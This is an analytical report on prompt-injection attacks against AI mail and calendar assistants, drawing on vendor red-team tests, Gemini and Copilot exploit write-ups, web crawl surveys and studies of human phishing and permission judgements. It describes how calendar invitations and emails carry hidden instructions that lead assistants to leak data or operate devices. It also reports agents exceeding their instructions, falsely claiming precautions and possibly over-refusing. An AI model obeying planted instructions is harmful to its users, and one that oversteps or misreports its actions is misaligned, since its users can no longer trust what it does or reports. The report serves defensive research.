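OpenAI's tests of a product called "dots" are closer to Ana's situation. Dots are assistants that run continuously on GPT-6 Astra, use a person's connected apps and follow up by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI had GPT-Red write emails from realistic senders to try to make the assistant disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red had information about the assistant's task, its tools and the policy on when it must ask its user for confirmation.

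In one version of the test, each run delivered 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. Across 100 runs, none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the other version, GPT-Red repeatedly revised a single email after seeing how the assistant had responded, and sent each revision to a fresh copy of the assistant. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

If the 16,600 attack emails were independent trials, we could be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.018%. But emails in the same run reach the same assistant and may fail for the same reason. If each of the 100 runs counts as one trial instead, a successful attack could occur in up to 3% of runs. Both limits apply only to attacks like GPT-Red's.

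People also attacked dots by impersonating coworkers or posing as online marketplaces and other services. Several tried to add outsiders to internal meetings or to send data from a company address to a Gmail account, but all these attempts failed. The first round of testing found weaknesses in how the assistant handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which mitigated these problems in the scenarios it tested.

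In the runs that OpenAI inspected, the assistant often flagged suspicious requests, refrained from risky actions and notified or consulted the user. This is what Ana would want when an impostor asks for her private data. But OpenAI does not report how well the assistant handled the 334 genuine emails in each run, so the result could partly reflect excessive caution.

### One message to a million assistants

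An attack that rarely succeeds can still have many victims, because sending another email costs almost nothing. Anthropic notes that one text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If one message reached a million assistants and succeeded 0.2% of the time, it would work on 2,000 of them. Even at 0.018%, the upper limit for dots if the emails were independent, it would work on 180.

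These calculations treat every message as average, but an attacker would send the best one available. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded, or about 15, all in the same scenario. Shade made 200 attempts in that scenario, so its success rate there was about 7.5%. At that rate, an attacker targeting a million assistants in the same position would succeed about 75,000 times.

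The assistants of a million real users would have different tools and jobs, and most would probably not be doing the task on which the attack depends. The developer may also notice and block an attack that spreads widely. But copies of the same model tend to react to the same text in the same way, so a message that works on one copy is likely to work on many others with a similar setup. The average rate therefore cannot predict how many assistants a particular campaign would compromise.

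### Hidden commands and false claims of authority

Anthropic defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's results. The Gray Swan attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, so a model can resist many of them by recognising that nobody would want the action. Some of the 1,130 attacks may well cite a false approval or an invented company policy, as many of the successful messages in the study by Nasr and colleagues did. But Anthropic does not sort the attacks by the kind of claim they contain, so the 2.0% figure for Opus 5 does not show how the model responds to plausible but false claims of authority.

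Results for Mythos 5.1 suggest that resisting injections and judging authority are partly separate abilities. Anthropic reports that the model was its most robust on the Gray Swan injection benchmark, but that in a separate audit of its behaviour it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. The comparison is imperfect because the audit covers many kinds of misconduct, and the false claims in it need not come from an email or web page.

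OpenAI's mail test comes closer to the problem, since it included realistic senders and its human testers impersonated coworkers. But its attackers still wanted conspicuous actions, such as diverting a payment, which an assistant might refuse or check no matter who requested them. In the forged-authority experiment described earlier, the attacker wanted only a reply and eventually got one in nearly every scenario. However, that assistant ran on an older model and was told not to ask its user first, whereas dots could ask, which may matter as much as the newer model.

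OpenAI also tested Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. With the standard confirmation policy (written instructions about when to ask), Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.0%. Without the policy, the rates were 3.4% and 18.8%. The policy helped the older model much more, perhaps because Astra had already learned to be careful.

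In another test, dots carried out a series of related tasks. What they were allowed to do often changed without the user saying so, and they had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found moderate violations in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. These included carrying information from one task into an unrelated one and editing a shared document. None were severe, and OpenAI thinks a reasonable user might not strongly object to them.

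OpenAI designed the workplace test to be difficult, so its rates don't describe ordinary use. But in the longer test, an assistant that had resisted every malicious email still misjudged what it was allowed to do when nobody was attacking it. OpenAI found a similar weakness in a second model that reviews some of the assistant's actions. The reviewing model caught most forbidden actions but did slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

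### "Nearly solved" and "never fully solved"

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on the result that no attack succeeded in 129 browsing scenarios. It contrasts that result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The optimistic view of browsing has good support. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate against the model alone fell by a factor of about eight, and auto mode stopped the remaining attacks. The model's rates for coding and computer use fell by a factor of about 13. Someone who sends the same hidden command to thousands of people would have far less success against these systems than against those of a year earlier.

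OpenAI's statement is about a complete solution, which no attack rate can establish. A test can show that certain attacks fail, but it can't rule out a better one, as Nasr and colleagues demonstrated with their adaptive attacks. When Anthropic published its results for Opus 5, it was still setting up the programme that pays outsiders to attack the model directly.

Even a low attack success rate may be too high where a successful attack would do serious harm. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described an earlier Anthropic result, a 1% attack success rate against an adaptive attacker, as a meaningful risk.

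OpenAI released dots while still working on known vulnerabilities. It judged the release appropriate because the attacks usually took a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. They also required either a user who had given the assistant very broad permission or advanced techniques spread across several apps.

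## What has happened to assistants in use

Attack rates from tests don't show whether anyone attacks real assistants, or whether real attacks do harm. Security researchers have repeatedly taken control of live products in demonstrations. Researchers have also found text on websites and in phishing emails that strangers wrote to steer AI systems, though finding such text doesn't show that it worked. Confirmed losses among users of mail and calendar assistants are much harder to find in public evidence.

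### The Gemini invitation study

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts and planted text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. An attack on Ana would have gone like this:

1. The attacker sends her a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. Unless her settings exclude unknown senders, the meeting appears in her calendar.
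2. She asks Gemini what she has on this week, and the calendar tool returns every title, including the attacker's.
3. The title imitates the end of the calendar data and claims that Ana has given a new order, which Gemini should carry out later.
4. She says "thanks", and Gemini carries it out.

The delay got around a restriction in Gemini, which consisted of a coordinating model and several specialised agents. The agent that read calendars could not call the one that controlled smart-home devices, but the coordinating model received the calendar agent's output and could call any of the other agents.

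The researchers sorted 14 scenarios into five classes of threat:

| Class | What the planted text takes over | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The current conversation | Abuse, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Information saved for later conversations | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The tool that fetched the text | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | Another of Gemini's agents | Opening windows, starting a boiler, switching lights |
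| Automatic app invocation | Another app on an Android phone | Filming the user over Zoom, finding the user's location, downloading a file, sending out meeting titles or email subjects, spreading a worm |

The paper describes all 14 attacks as demonstrated, but three of them extend other attacks. Phishing and the worm are arguments about what an attacker could do next, and another researcher had already demonstrated the memory attack.

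To rate the risks, Nassi and colleagues adapted a standard for the security of cars. They scored each scenario's impact on the user's money, daily operations, safety and privacy, and kept only the highest of the four scores. Opening the windows counts as critical because someone could then photograph the user at home, even though the direct financial loss is negligible. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3. Most attacks needed only a laptop (3), a computer science graduate (2), no particular moment (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and an everyday request from the user (2):

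$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". This label describes how easy an attack is, and none of the six scores reflects how often anyone tries it. The paper combines impact and likelihood and reports that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although its list puts 10 of 14 (71%) in that range.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google lists three changes in a statement that Nassi, Cohen and Yair published on the study's website. Gemini now asks for explicit approval before potentially risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or devices. Google also improved the removal of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It reran the original attacks with many variations and reports that the defences held.

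Nassi and colleagues separately estimate that their proposed guardrails would lower the likelihood score to about 1.17, just inside the range for "unlikely". The estimate is a judgement about how much more skill, equipment and time an attacker would need, and they did not test the guardrails or Google's fixes. One of their proposals is to run the assistant with and without the outside data and ask the user whenever the results differ. Like CausalArmor, this check would also react to a genuine email from Ana's dentist.

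Schneier (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*, concluded more bleakly from the study that there are infinitely many such attacks, with "no way to block them as a class". This is a fair objection to the classifier, which has to recognise each attack. It applies less to the approval step, because software can require the user's approval before opening a window, however the attacker words the invitation.

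### Leaks from Gemini and Copilot

In January 2026, the security firm Miggo reported another attack on Gemini through a calendar invitation. Willing (2026), in *A Google Calendar Invite, a Hidden Prompt*, quotes Miggo's head of research, Liad Eliyahu, on how it worked. The attacker wrote instructions in everyday language in the invitation's description. When the user asked a routine question about the schedule, Gemini summarised a particular day's private meetings and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. It then told the user the time slot was free. In many companies, the attacker could have read the new event.

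Google's separate model for detecting malicious prompts missed this one because the instructions looked safe, according to TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026). Eliyahu calls the text "plausible as a user request". A person might well ask Gemini to summarise a day's meetings and save the result as an event, so no one could tell from the wording alone that a stranger had written it.

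According to Android Authority, Miggo says the attack worked despite the changes Google made after the invitation study, and Google has since added protections against it. The approval step apparently did not cover creating an event. Removing suspicious links would not have helped, because the data left through the calendar itself.

EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, did use links. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, told Microsoft about it in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In a one-sentence description in the public register of software flaws, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft wrote that "Ai command injection" allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network.

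Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak a variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, in which a web address carries private data to the attacker's server. The attack needed only one email, and the victim did not have to do anything in particular. Willison argues that any system is exposed if it combines private data, text from attackers and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would stop the attack, but a mail assistant needs the first two to do its job, and one that answers mail needs all three.

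Microsoft already had a classifier to detect injections and software to remove links. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack evaded the classifier and then the link removal. Removing links was a sensible rule that required no understanding of the email, but the software did not enforce it completely.

Demonstrations have continued on other products. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack on the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends the victim €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description. When the victim asks about recent transactions, the assistant delivers a personalised phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme's company, Blue41, sells security for AI agents and presents the episode as a case study of its work. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026)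 reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July, one by attacking Claude for Chrome. In November, *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported an experiment at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' policies and lifted spending caps.

### Instructions planted on web pages

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that other people had published. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 typical phrases, such as variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions, and found 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, for instance in articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted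 the matches, labelling similar ones in groups and checking unclear ones individually.

Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts. Site operators had placed about four fifths of the injections, and most of the others were in material posted by third parties, such as job advertisements. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387.

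The next table shows what these injections were for. Some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections | Typical request |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Produce random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not reuse this profile |
| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the answer |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | Write about an unrelated subject |
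| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Extract secrets | 13 | Reveal the system's instructions |

Most of the people who wrote the injections seem to have wanted to keep automated visitors away or annoy them. Asking AI programs not to copy a website's biographies, for example, is not an attack on anyone's mailbox. Only 13 injections were attempts to extract secrets, and those targeted systems such as customer-support bots.

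Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, and the models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for commercial models such as GPT. When software reduced the page to plain text, small models followed the injection 8% of the time, probably because this removed the signs that the text had been invisible to human visitors. The low rates for longer formats are less reassuring than they look, because many small models ran out of room and produced no usable summary.

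These figures cover only summaries, so they do not show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action. The researchers report that 99% of the injections directly told the model to abandon its task, but this largely reflects their search, which looked for phrases that do that. It would have missed a page that falsely claimed a refund had been approved. They describe their count as a lower bound because it also omits text in images, most text in other languages and pages that show injections only to AI visitors.

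The problem may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in Common Crawl in February 2026 than in November 2025, although Google did not estimate how common they were. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler, a network security company, had found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. These are closer to real attacks on an assistant's user than most of the injections in the survey.

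### Phishing emails aimed at assistants

On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described phishing emails aimed at both a person and that person's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises Barracuda's findings. One email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. The recipient saw a password-protected attachment that would steal credentials or install malware. Hidden text addressed to the recipient's assistant could make it describe the email as legitimate or urgent in its summary.

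Barracuda also described an invoice with a hidden passage that told the assistant to add a false priority task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who trusted the assistant's summary might then wire money to the attacker. The assistant would not need permission to make payments, so even a read-only assistant could enable this attack, which somebody has apparently tried.

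Barracuda, which sells email security, did not say how widespread the campaign was or report that any assistant had obeyed the text. Its advice includes removing hidden text before a model reads an email and requiring human approval for payments. Barracuda's earlier post on attacks against AI tools, *Threat Spotlight* (2025), recommends the company's own email protection suite. ClawBeat's *Using an AI Agent Makes You a Sucker for Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that Malwarebytes, another security company, warned later in October that hidden instructions in phishing emails could manipulate assistants. Both companies may be right, but they profit if customers worry about the threat.

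Counts of hidden text can also mislead because they can include text that isn't aimed at assistants like Ana's. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda found more than a million phishing emails with invisible text. That text was harmless filler, added to confuse spam filters, and contained no instructions for assistants. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, August 2025) describes a Gmail phishing campaign with possible hidden prompts, but those seemed to target automated security analysis. An email counts as an attack on an assistant like Ana's only if it contains text that tries to change what the assistant does or tells her.

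### Confirmed losses

A limited search of news coverage through early December 2026 found no reported case in which a user lost money or private data because a mail or calendar assistant read an injection, though such cases may exist.

Official statements about known flaws also report no known attacks. Microsoft said that nobody had taken customer data through EchoLeak, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Three days after the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded its exploitation as "none". Willing reports that Microsoft also found no evidence of attacks through Reprompt, a Copilot flaw that exposed personal data after one click. Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft is well placed to detect attacks because Copilot runs on its servers, but it also has an interest in reporting none.

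Harm without an attacker is better documented than harm from attacks. The overstepping tests described earlier were based on 44 real incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. The cause is also easier to see when the user's own agent has just deleted something.

Published demonstrations make attacks look easier than they are, because researchers give talks about breaking assistants such as Gemini but usually have nothing to publish when they fail. A list of successful demonstrations therefore doesn't show how often attacks fail.

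Records probably undercount the harm. A company can fix a flaw in its online service without customers noticing, and may never announce the flaw if no outsider found it. Victims may not notice an attack. In the calendar attack, Gemini told the user that a time slot was free, and in EchoLeak the user might have seen nothing unusual. If an employee pays a false invoice because an assistant's summary marked it as urgent, the company will probably record the loss as ordinary payment fraud and may never check what the assistant had read.

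A rough calculation shows how much could go missing. Let $N$ be the number of successful attacks, $n$ the chance that the victim notices, $t$ the chance that someone then traces the harm to the assistant, and $r$ the chance that someone publishes the case. The expected number of public cases is

$$N \times n \times t \times r$$

With invented values of 10%, 20% and 25% for the three chances, one successful attack in 200 would become public. After 200 successful attacks, there would still be a 37% chance that the public had heard of none. After 2,000, that chance would be almost zero. Under these assumptions, the lack of public reports is evidence against large-scale harm but only weak evidence against scattered cases.

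The history is also short. Google made its agent Spark free only in November 2026, and many earlier assistants could summarise mail but not send it. Criminals may have had little reason to attack assistants while ordinary phishing still worked on people. The lack of known losses therefore reflects a period when assistants had fewer users and could do less than they can now.

### Which safeguard would have stopped each attack

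For each case, the table lists whether either of two safeguards would have stopped the attack. One is a context-blind rule, and the other is a correct judgement about who wrote the text and what the user had asked for. The answers are inferred from how each attack worked, since nobody reran the attacks with these safeguards.

| Case | Would a context-blind rule have stopped it? | Would good judgement have stopped it? |
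|---|---|---|
| Invitation opens windows or starts Zoom | Yes: ask the user before any action in another app | Yes: the user asked only for the schedule |
| Invitation makes Gemini abuse or spam the user | Partly: a word list catches abuse, but not spam | Yes: the sender has no say in Gemini's replies |
| Invitation leaks meetings through a new event | Yes: never copy private details into an event that others can read | Yes: the user did not ask for a new event |
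| EchoLeak | Yes: block every link or image that could carry data out | Yes: an outsider has no authority over company files |
| Bank transfer delivers a phishing message | Yes, at a cost: keep transfer descriptions away from the model | Yes: whoever sends €0.02 does not speak for the bank |
| Web page tells the model to write nonsense | Mostly: remove text that visitors cannot see | Yes: the order did not come from the user |
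| Phishing email asks for a favourable summary | Only while the request is hidden: remove invisible text | Yes, if the assistant ignores a sender's claims about the sender's own email |
| Invoice changes a supplier's payment details | Only while the command is hidden, or if a person must approve changes | Only with a check against the supplier's known details |

Context-blind rules do well here. In the most dramatic cases, the assistant did something unrelated to the user's request, which a limit on its tools would have stopped whatever was in the invitation. Removing invisible text would also have been effective on the web. Of 15,387 injections there, Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% were hidden from human visitors and confirmed only 236 as visible. Most of the rest had disappeared from their pages by the time they checked.

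However, the choice of cases favours the rules. Researchers want a demonstration that nobody can dispute, and a video of windows opening by themselves is more convincing than an appointment on the wrong day. Searches for hidden text and stock phrases also find attacks that a simple filter can remove. Most of this evidence leaves out plausible lies in ordinary prose, which the rules handle worst.

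Requiring Gemini to ask before creating any event would have stopped Miggo's attack, but it would also interrupt every user who wanted emailed invitations added to a calendar. A narrower rule would block only events that reveal private details to other people, but it would need confidentiality labels like those in FIDES. Rules also protect only where the software enforces them, and both EchoLeak and the attacks in the invitation study got past existing restrictions.

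The invoice is the hardest case. Suppose the attacker hides nothing and writes that the supplier has changed banks. As with the forged refund approval, nobody could tell from the wording whether the claim is true, and the company's records would show the old account either way. Somebody would have to call the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

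## Studies of human judgement, as a comparison and as a safeguard

Companies already trust people to open mail from strangers, even though some will pay a false invoice. An AI assistant that judged messages as well as a person does would arguably be reliable enough for the same work. Developers also rely on human judgement when they make an assistant ask its user before acting. Researchers have measured how often people make mistakes in both roles.

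### How people resist manipulation

A drive-through worker would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer just because a customer asked for them while ordering. Schneier and Raghavan (January 2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, attribute this to three kinds of defence. Instinct makes people careful about anything with a large or irreversible downside. Through social learning, they work out whom to trust by remembering who helped them and who cheated. Institutions train them in procedures and tell them which decisions to pass to a manager.

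These defences help people judge three layers of context. A human secretary reading the email about Ana's appointment would notice how the message looked (the perceptual layer), consider who sent it (relational) and know what a secretary may do in response (normative). The layers can conflict, as when employees obey a superior's order that they believe breaks the rules.

People also stop and reconsider when something seems off, which Schneier and Raghavan call an "interruption reflex." They regard its absence in language models as an engineering deficiency, so better engineering might supply it.

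Forged authority, which worked well on models in the experiments described earlier, also works on people. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees.

Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an AI agent can be only two of fast, smart and secure. For a drive-through they would choose fast and secure, using a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager. Ana's assistant has to be smart enough to handle varied mail. By their reasoning, she must choose between an assistant that often stops to ask her and one that sometimes does what a stranger wants. The trilemma is a rule of thumb that they offer without proof. It also assumes that the manager, or Ana, will judge better than the model.

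### Phishing tests on employees

The best measurements of human judgement about email come from employers who send their own staff fake phishing messages. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study at a company with more than 56,000 employees. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyses a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider. Both studies randomised which employees received training after falling for a message.

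| Measure | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Fake phishing emails per person | 8 | Up to 8 |
| Share of emails that got a click | 5.67% | 1.8% to 30.8%, depending on the email |
| Employees who clicked at least once | 32.1% | 56% |
| Effect of training | 16% more clicks in the trained group | Failure rate 1.7 percentage points lower |

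No single human error rate can serve as a standard. At UC San Diego Health, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Avoiding one message was also a poor predictor of avoiding later ones. By the end of the first month, 9.7% of employees had failed at least once, and by the end of the eighth, more than half had.

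The training may have had so little effect because few people absorbed it. Ho and colleagues found that over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. In the study by Lain and colleagues, the training was voluntary, and 43% of the survey respondents who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. That feeling may have made them less careful.

Mindfulness training had better results. It encourages people to pause and think about a message, which resembles the interruption reflex. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews a field experiment with 355 university students and staff, and reports a response rate of 7.5% after mindfulness training and 13.4% after training in rules. But this experiment was far smaller than the other two.

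### Are models more gullible than people?

Schneier and Raghavan wrote that current models were "far more gullible than people" and fell for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader. Later results contradict this for the best models and ordinary attacks. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) gave six email agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, phishing messages from public collections. The agents caught every message and complied with none. Those collections are old, so the models may have seen some of the messages in training.

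Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which some 2,000 people emailed an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to extract a secret. All 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials in response to an email, and following that rule is easier than deciding whether Ana's dentist may move her appointment.

Models do worse when an attacker holds a conversation with them. In *SEA*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) built simulated payment, shopping, work and other apps in which an assistant could spend money and read private data. GPT-5.4 played an attacker who could only send messages. It could, for example, pose as someone the user trusts and ask for small sums before larger ones. In 160 tasks in Chinese, the attacker got money or sensitive information 16.9% of the time against GPT-6, 35.0% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B,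 a small model.

SEA also gives some support to the idea that models lack an interruption reflex. Where the test measured whether models would verify something, such as by calling a relative to confirm a story, every model did so less than 32% of the time. GPT-6 did so only 13.8% of the time and mostly resisted the attacks without checking. Because every SEA task contains an attack, the results don't show how often GPT-6 would have turned away an honest person.

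Some models also wrote that they had taken precautions when they had not. For instance, an assistant might write that it had called the police when it had not used any tool. A user who believed this would think the problem had been dealt with.

Adding open commands to the attacker's messages raised the attack's success rate from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6 but lowered it from 35.0% to 15.6% against Opus 4.6, perhaps because Opus more easily detected the cruder messages as attacks.

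None of these experiments gave people and models the same messages. The claim that models are far easier to fool than people seems out of date for leading models facing ordinary phishing, but it may still be true for small models or when attackers adapt.

### Why the error rates are not equivalent

An assistant could be more dangerous than a human secretary with the same error rate. If one employee in 20 falls for a phishing email, some of the other 19 report it. Lain and colleagues estimate that a phishing campaign aimed at 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one within five minutes. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same email, so they may give no such warning.

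An attacker can also practise on a model in private. Tan and colleagues had one language model write phishing emails and another improve its instructions based on how the target agent responded. They scored each agent's susceptibility from 0 to 1, combining the messages it missed with those it obeyed. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.95 for Qwen3.7-Plus but stayed comparatively stable for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker who tried this on Ana's secretary would risk making the secretary suspicious, and would have only one secretary to practise on.

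The third difference is volume. A secretary who saw 20 malicious messages a year and fell for 5% of them would make one mistake a year. An assistant that fell for only 0.5% would make just as many if it read 200. It may well read more, because it can search old mail, attachments and web pages that no secretary would open, and it can read text that people cannot see.

The human studies also differ in counting clicks on phishing links. A click may cause no harm if the employee then closes the page, whereas an assistant that sends a payment has already done the damage. Lain and colleagues recorded a further dangerous step, such as entering a password, for 4.14% of emails.

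### What people do with permission prompts

Many products try to make up for a model's errors by asking the user. Phones asked users for permission before AI assistants existed, and *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how many questions users would have to answer to have full control. The researchers lent modified Android phones to 36 people for a week and logged 27 million requests by apps for protected resources. Earlier research had recommended asking the user about 12 kinds of permission, including access to location and text messages. Apps requested these about 213 times an hour per person.

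Nobody could answer that many questions, but the participants cared about the answers. They were shown screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request, and said they would have blocked 35% of the requests. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data for what it was doing. Asking only once per app would not capture these preferences, because someone might accept a request while using the app but object to the same request when the phone was idle.

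AI agents have brought the problem back. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, put the figure at 97% in August. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

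*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had enabled automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode, which decides on the user's behalf, blocked 89% of the same commands.

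The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers' own files were not at risk, and they might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

People did better in a study closer to Ana's situation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant handling email, a calendar and a trip. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who decided on every action blocked an average of 59.6% of those seven. Some approvals were hardly mistakes, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed. But 35% let it read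 private messages.

### Fifty requests a day

Suppose Ana's assistant asks for approval 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is hostile. She approves 95% of everything, without distinguishing hostile requests from harmless ones. A hostile request arrives every 20 days on average, and she refuses one in 20 of them, so she catches one about every 400 days. The chance that she approves at least one in the first 30 days is

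$$1-(1-0.001 \times 0.95)^{1500} \approx 76\%$$

Over a year she approves about 17 of 18 hostile requests and refuses some 912 harmless ones.

Nobody could tell this from her approval rate alone, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of the same requests. The relevant measure is the share of hostile requests she refuses, so the table applies the rates from the two experiments to her 18.25 expected hostile requests a year.

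| Reviewer | Share refused | Caught per year | Approved per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, approving 95% of everything | 5% | 0.9 | 17.3 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 2.5 | 15.8 |
| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | 59.6% | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 16.2 | 2.0 |

The experiments used different kinds of action, so the rows are only illustrations. The figure from Yan's participants is probably too optimistic for Ana. More than a third of the actions the participants saw were out of bounds, which gave them reason to stay alert for a session of about 11 minutes. Ana would see one hostile request in three weeks.

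The classifier's figure may not hold against an attacker who studies the classifier. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to get malicious code past auto mode that worked 80% of the time, according to Willison. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and issued a command to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

The classifier also has trouble with context. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's consent as covering the action. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not necessarily permit deleting its history. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high.

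### Fewer and better-timed questions

Wijesekera and colleagues propose not asking about requests that are expected, reversible or of no concern to the user. Software then has to recognise such requests, which requires some understanding of context. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) draws on contextual integrity and suggests that the system grant appropriate requests, refuse inappropriate ones and ask the user only when it cannot decide.

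Asking people fewer questions may not be enough. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled the clearly permitted actions, so each person answered ten questions instead of 18. People still approved 46.1% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40.3% when they decided on everything. In another version, people set rules beforehand for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved 66.8% of the actions they were asked about that went too far.

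The kind of question users are asked seems to matter more. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach, without having noticed any danger, but they do seem to read it. Tsai and Bagdasarian similarly suggest that users of their system could approve a readable policy once, before the task begins. Ana might then notice that her request to update her calendar had produced permission to send mail.

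A prompt can also tell the user that something is suspicious. Lain and colleagues put a warning above the fake phishing emails sent to some employees. Employees who saw a short warning clicked 1,427 times, 64% fewer than the 3,964 clicks from a group of similar size that saw no warning. A longer warning that listed reasons worked no better. However, the company added these warnings only to its fake phishing emails. People would probably pay less attention if the warnings also appeared on many genuine messages.

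### Undoing actions and checking elsewhere

If the user can undo an action, the assistant can take it first and report it afterwards. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, because programmers can review the changes and restore earlier versions. Ana's assistant could move an appointment and show her the old time alongside the new one. But it could not take back a reply that told an impostor when she was free. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents run a task to the end and leave the user to inspect the result, which is too late to stop an email or a payment.

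Even a reversible change can do harm if nobody notices it in time. If Ana doesn't see the new appointment until Wednesday, she has already missed the real one on Tuesday.

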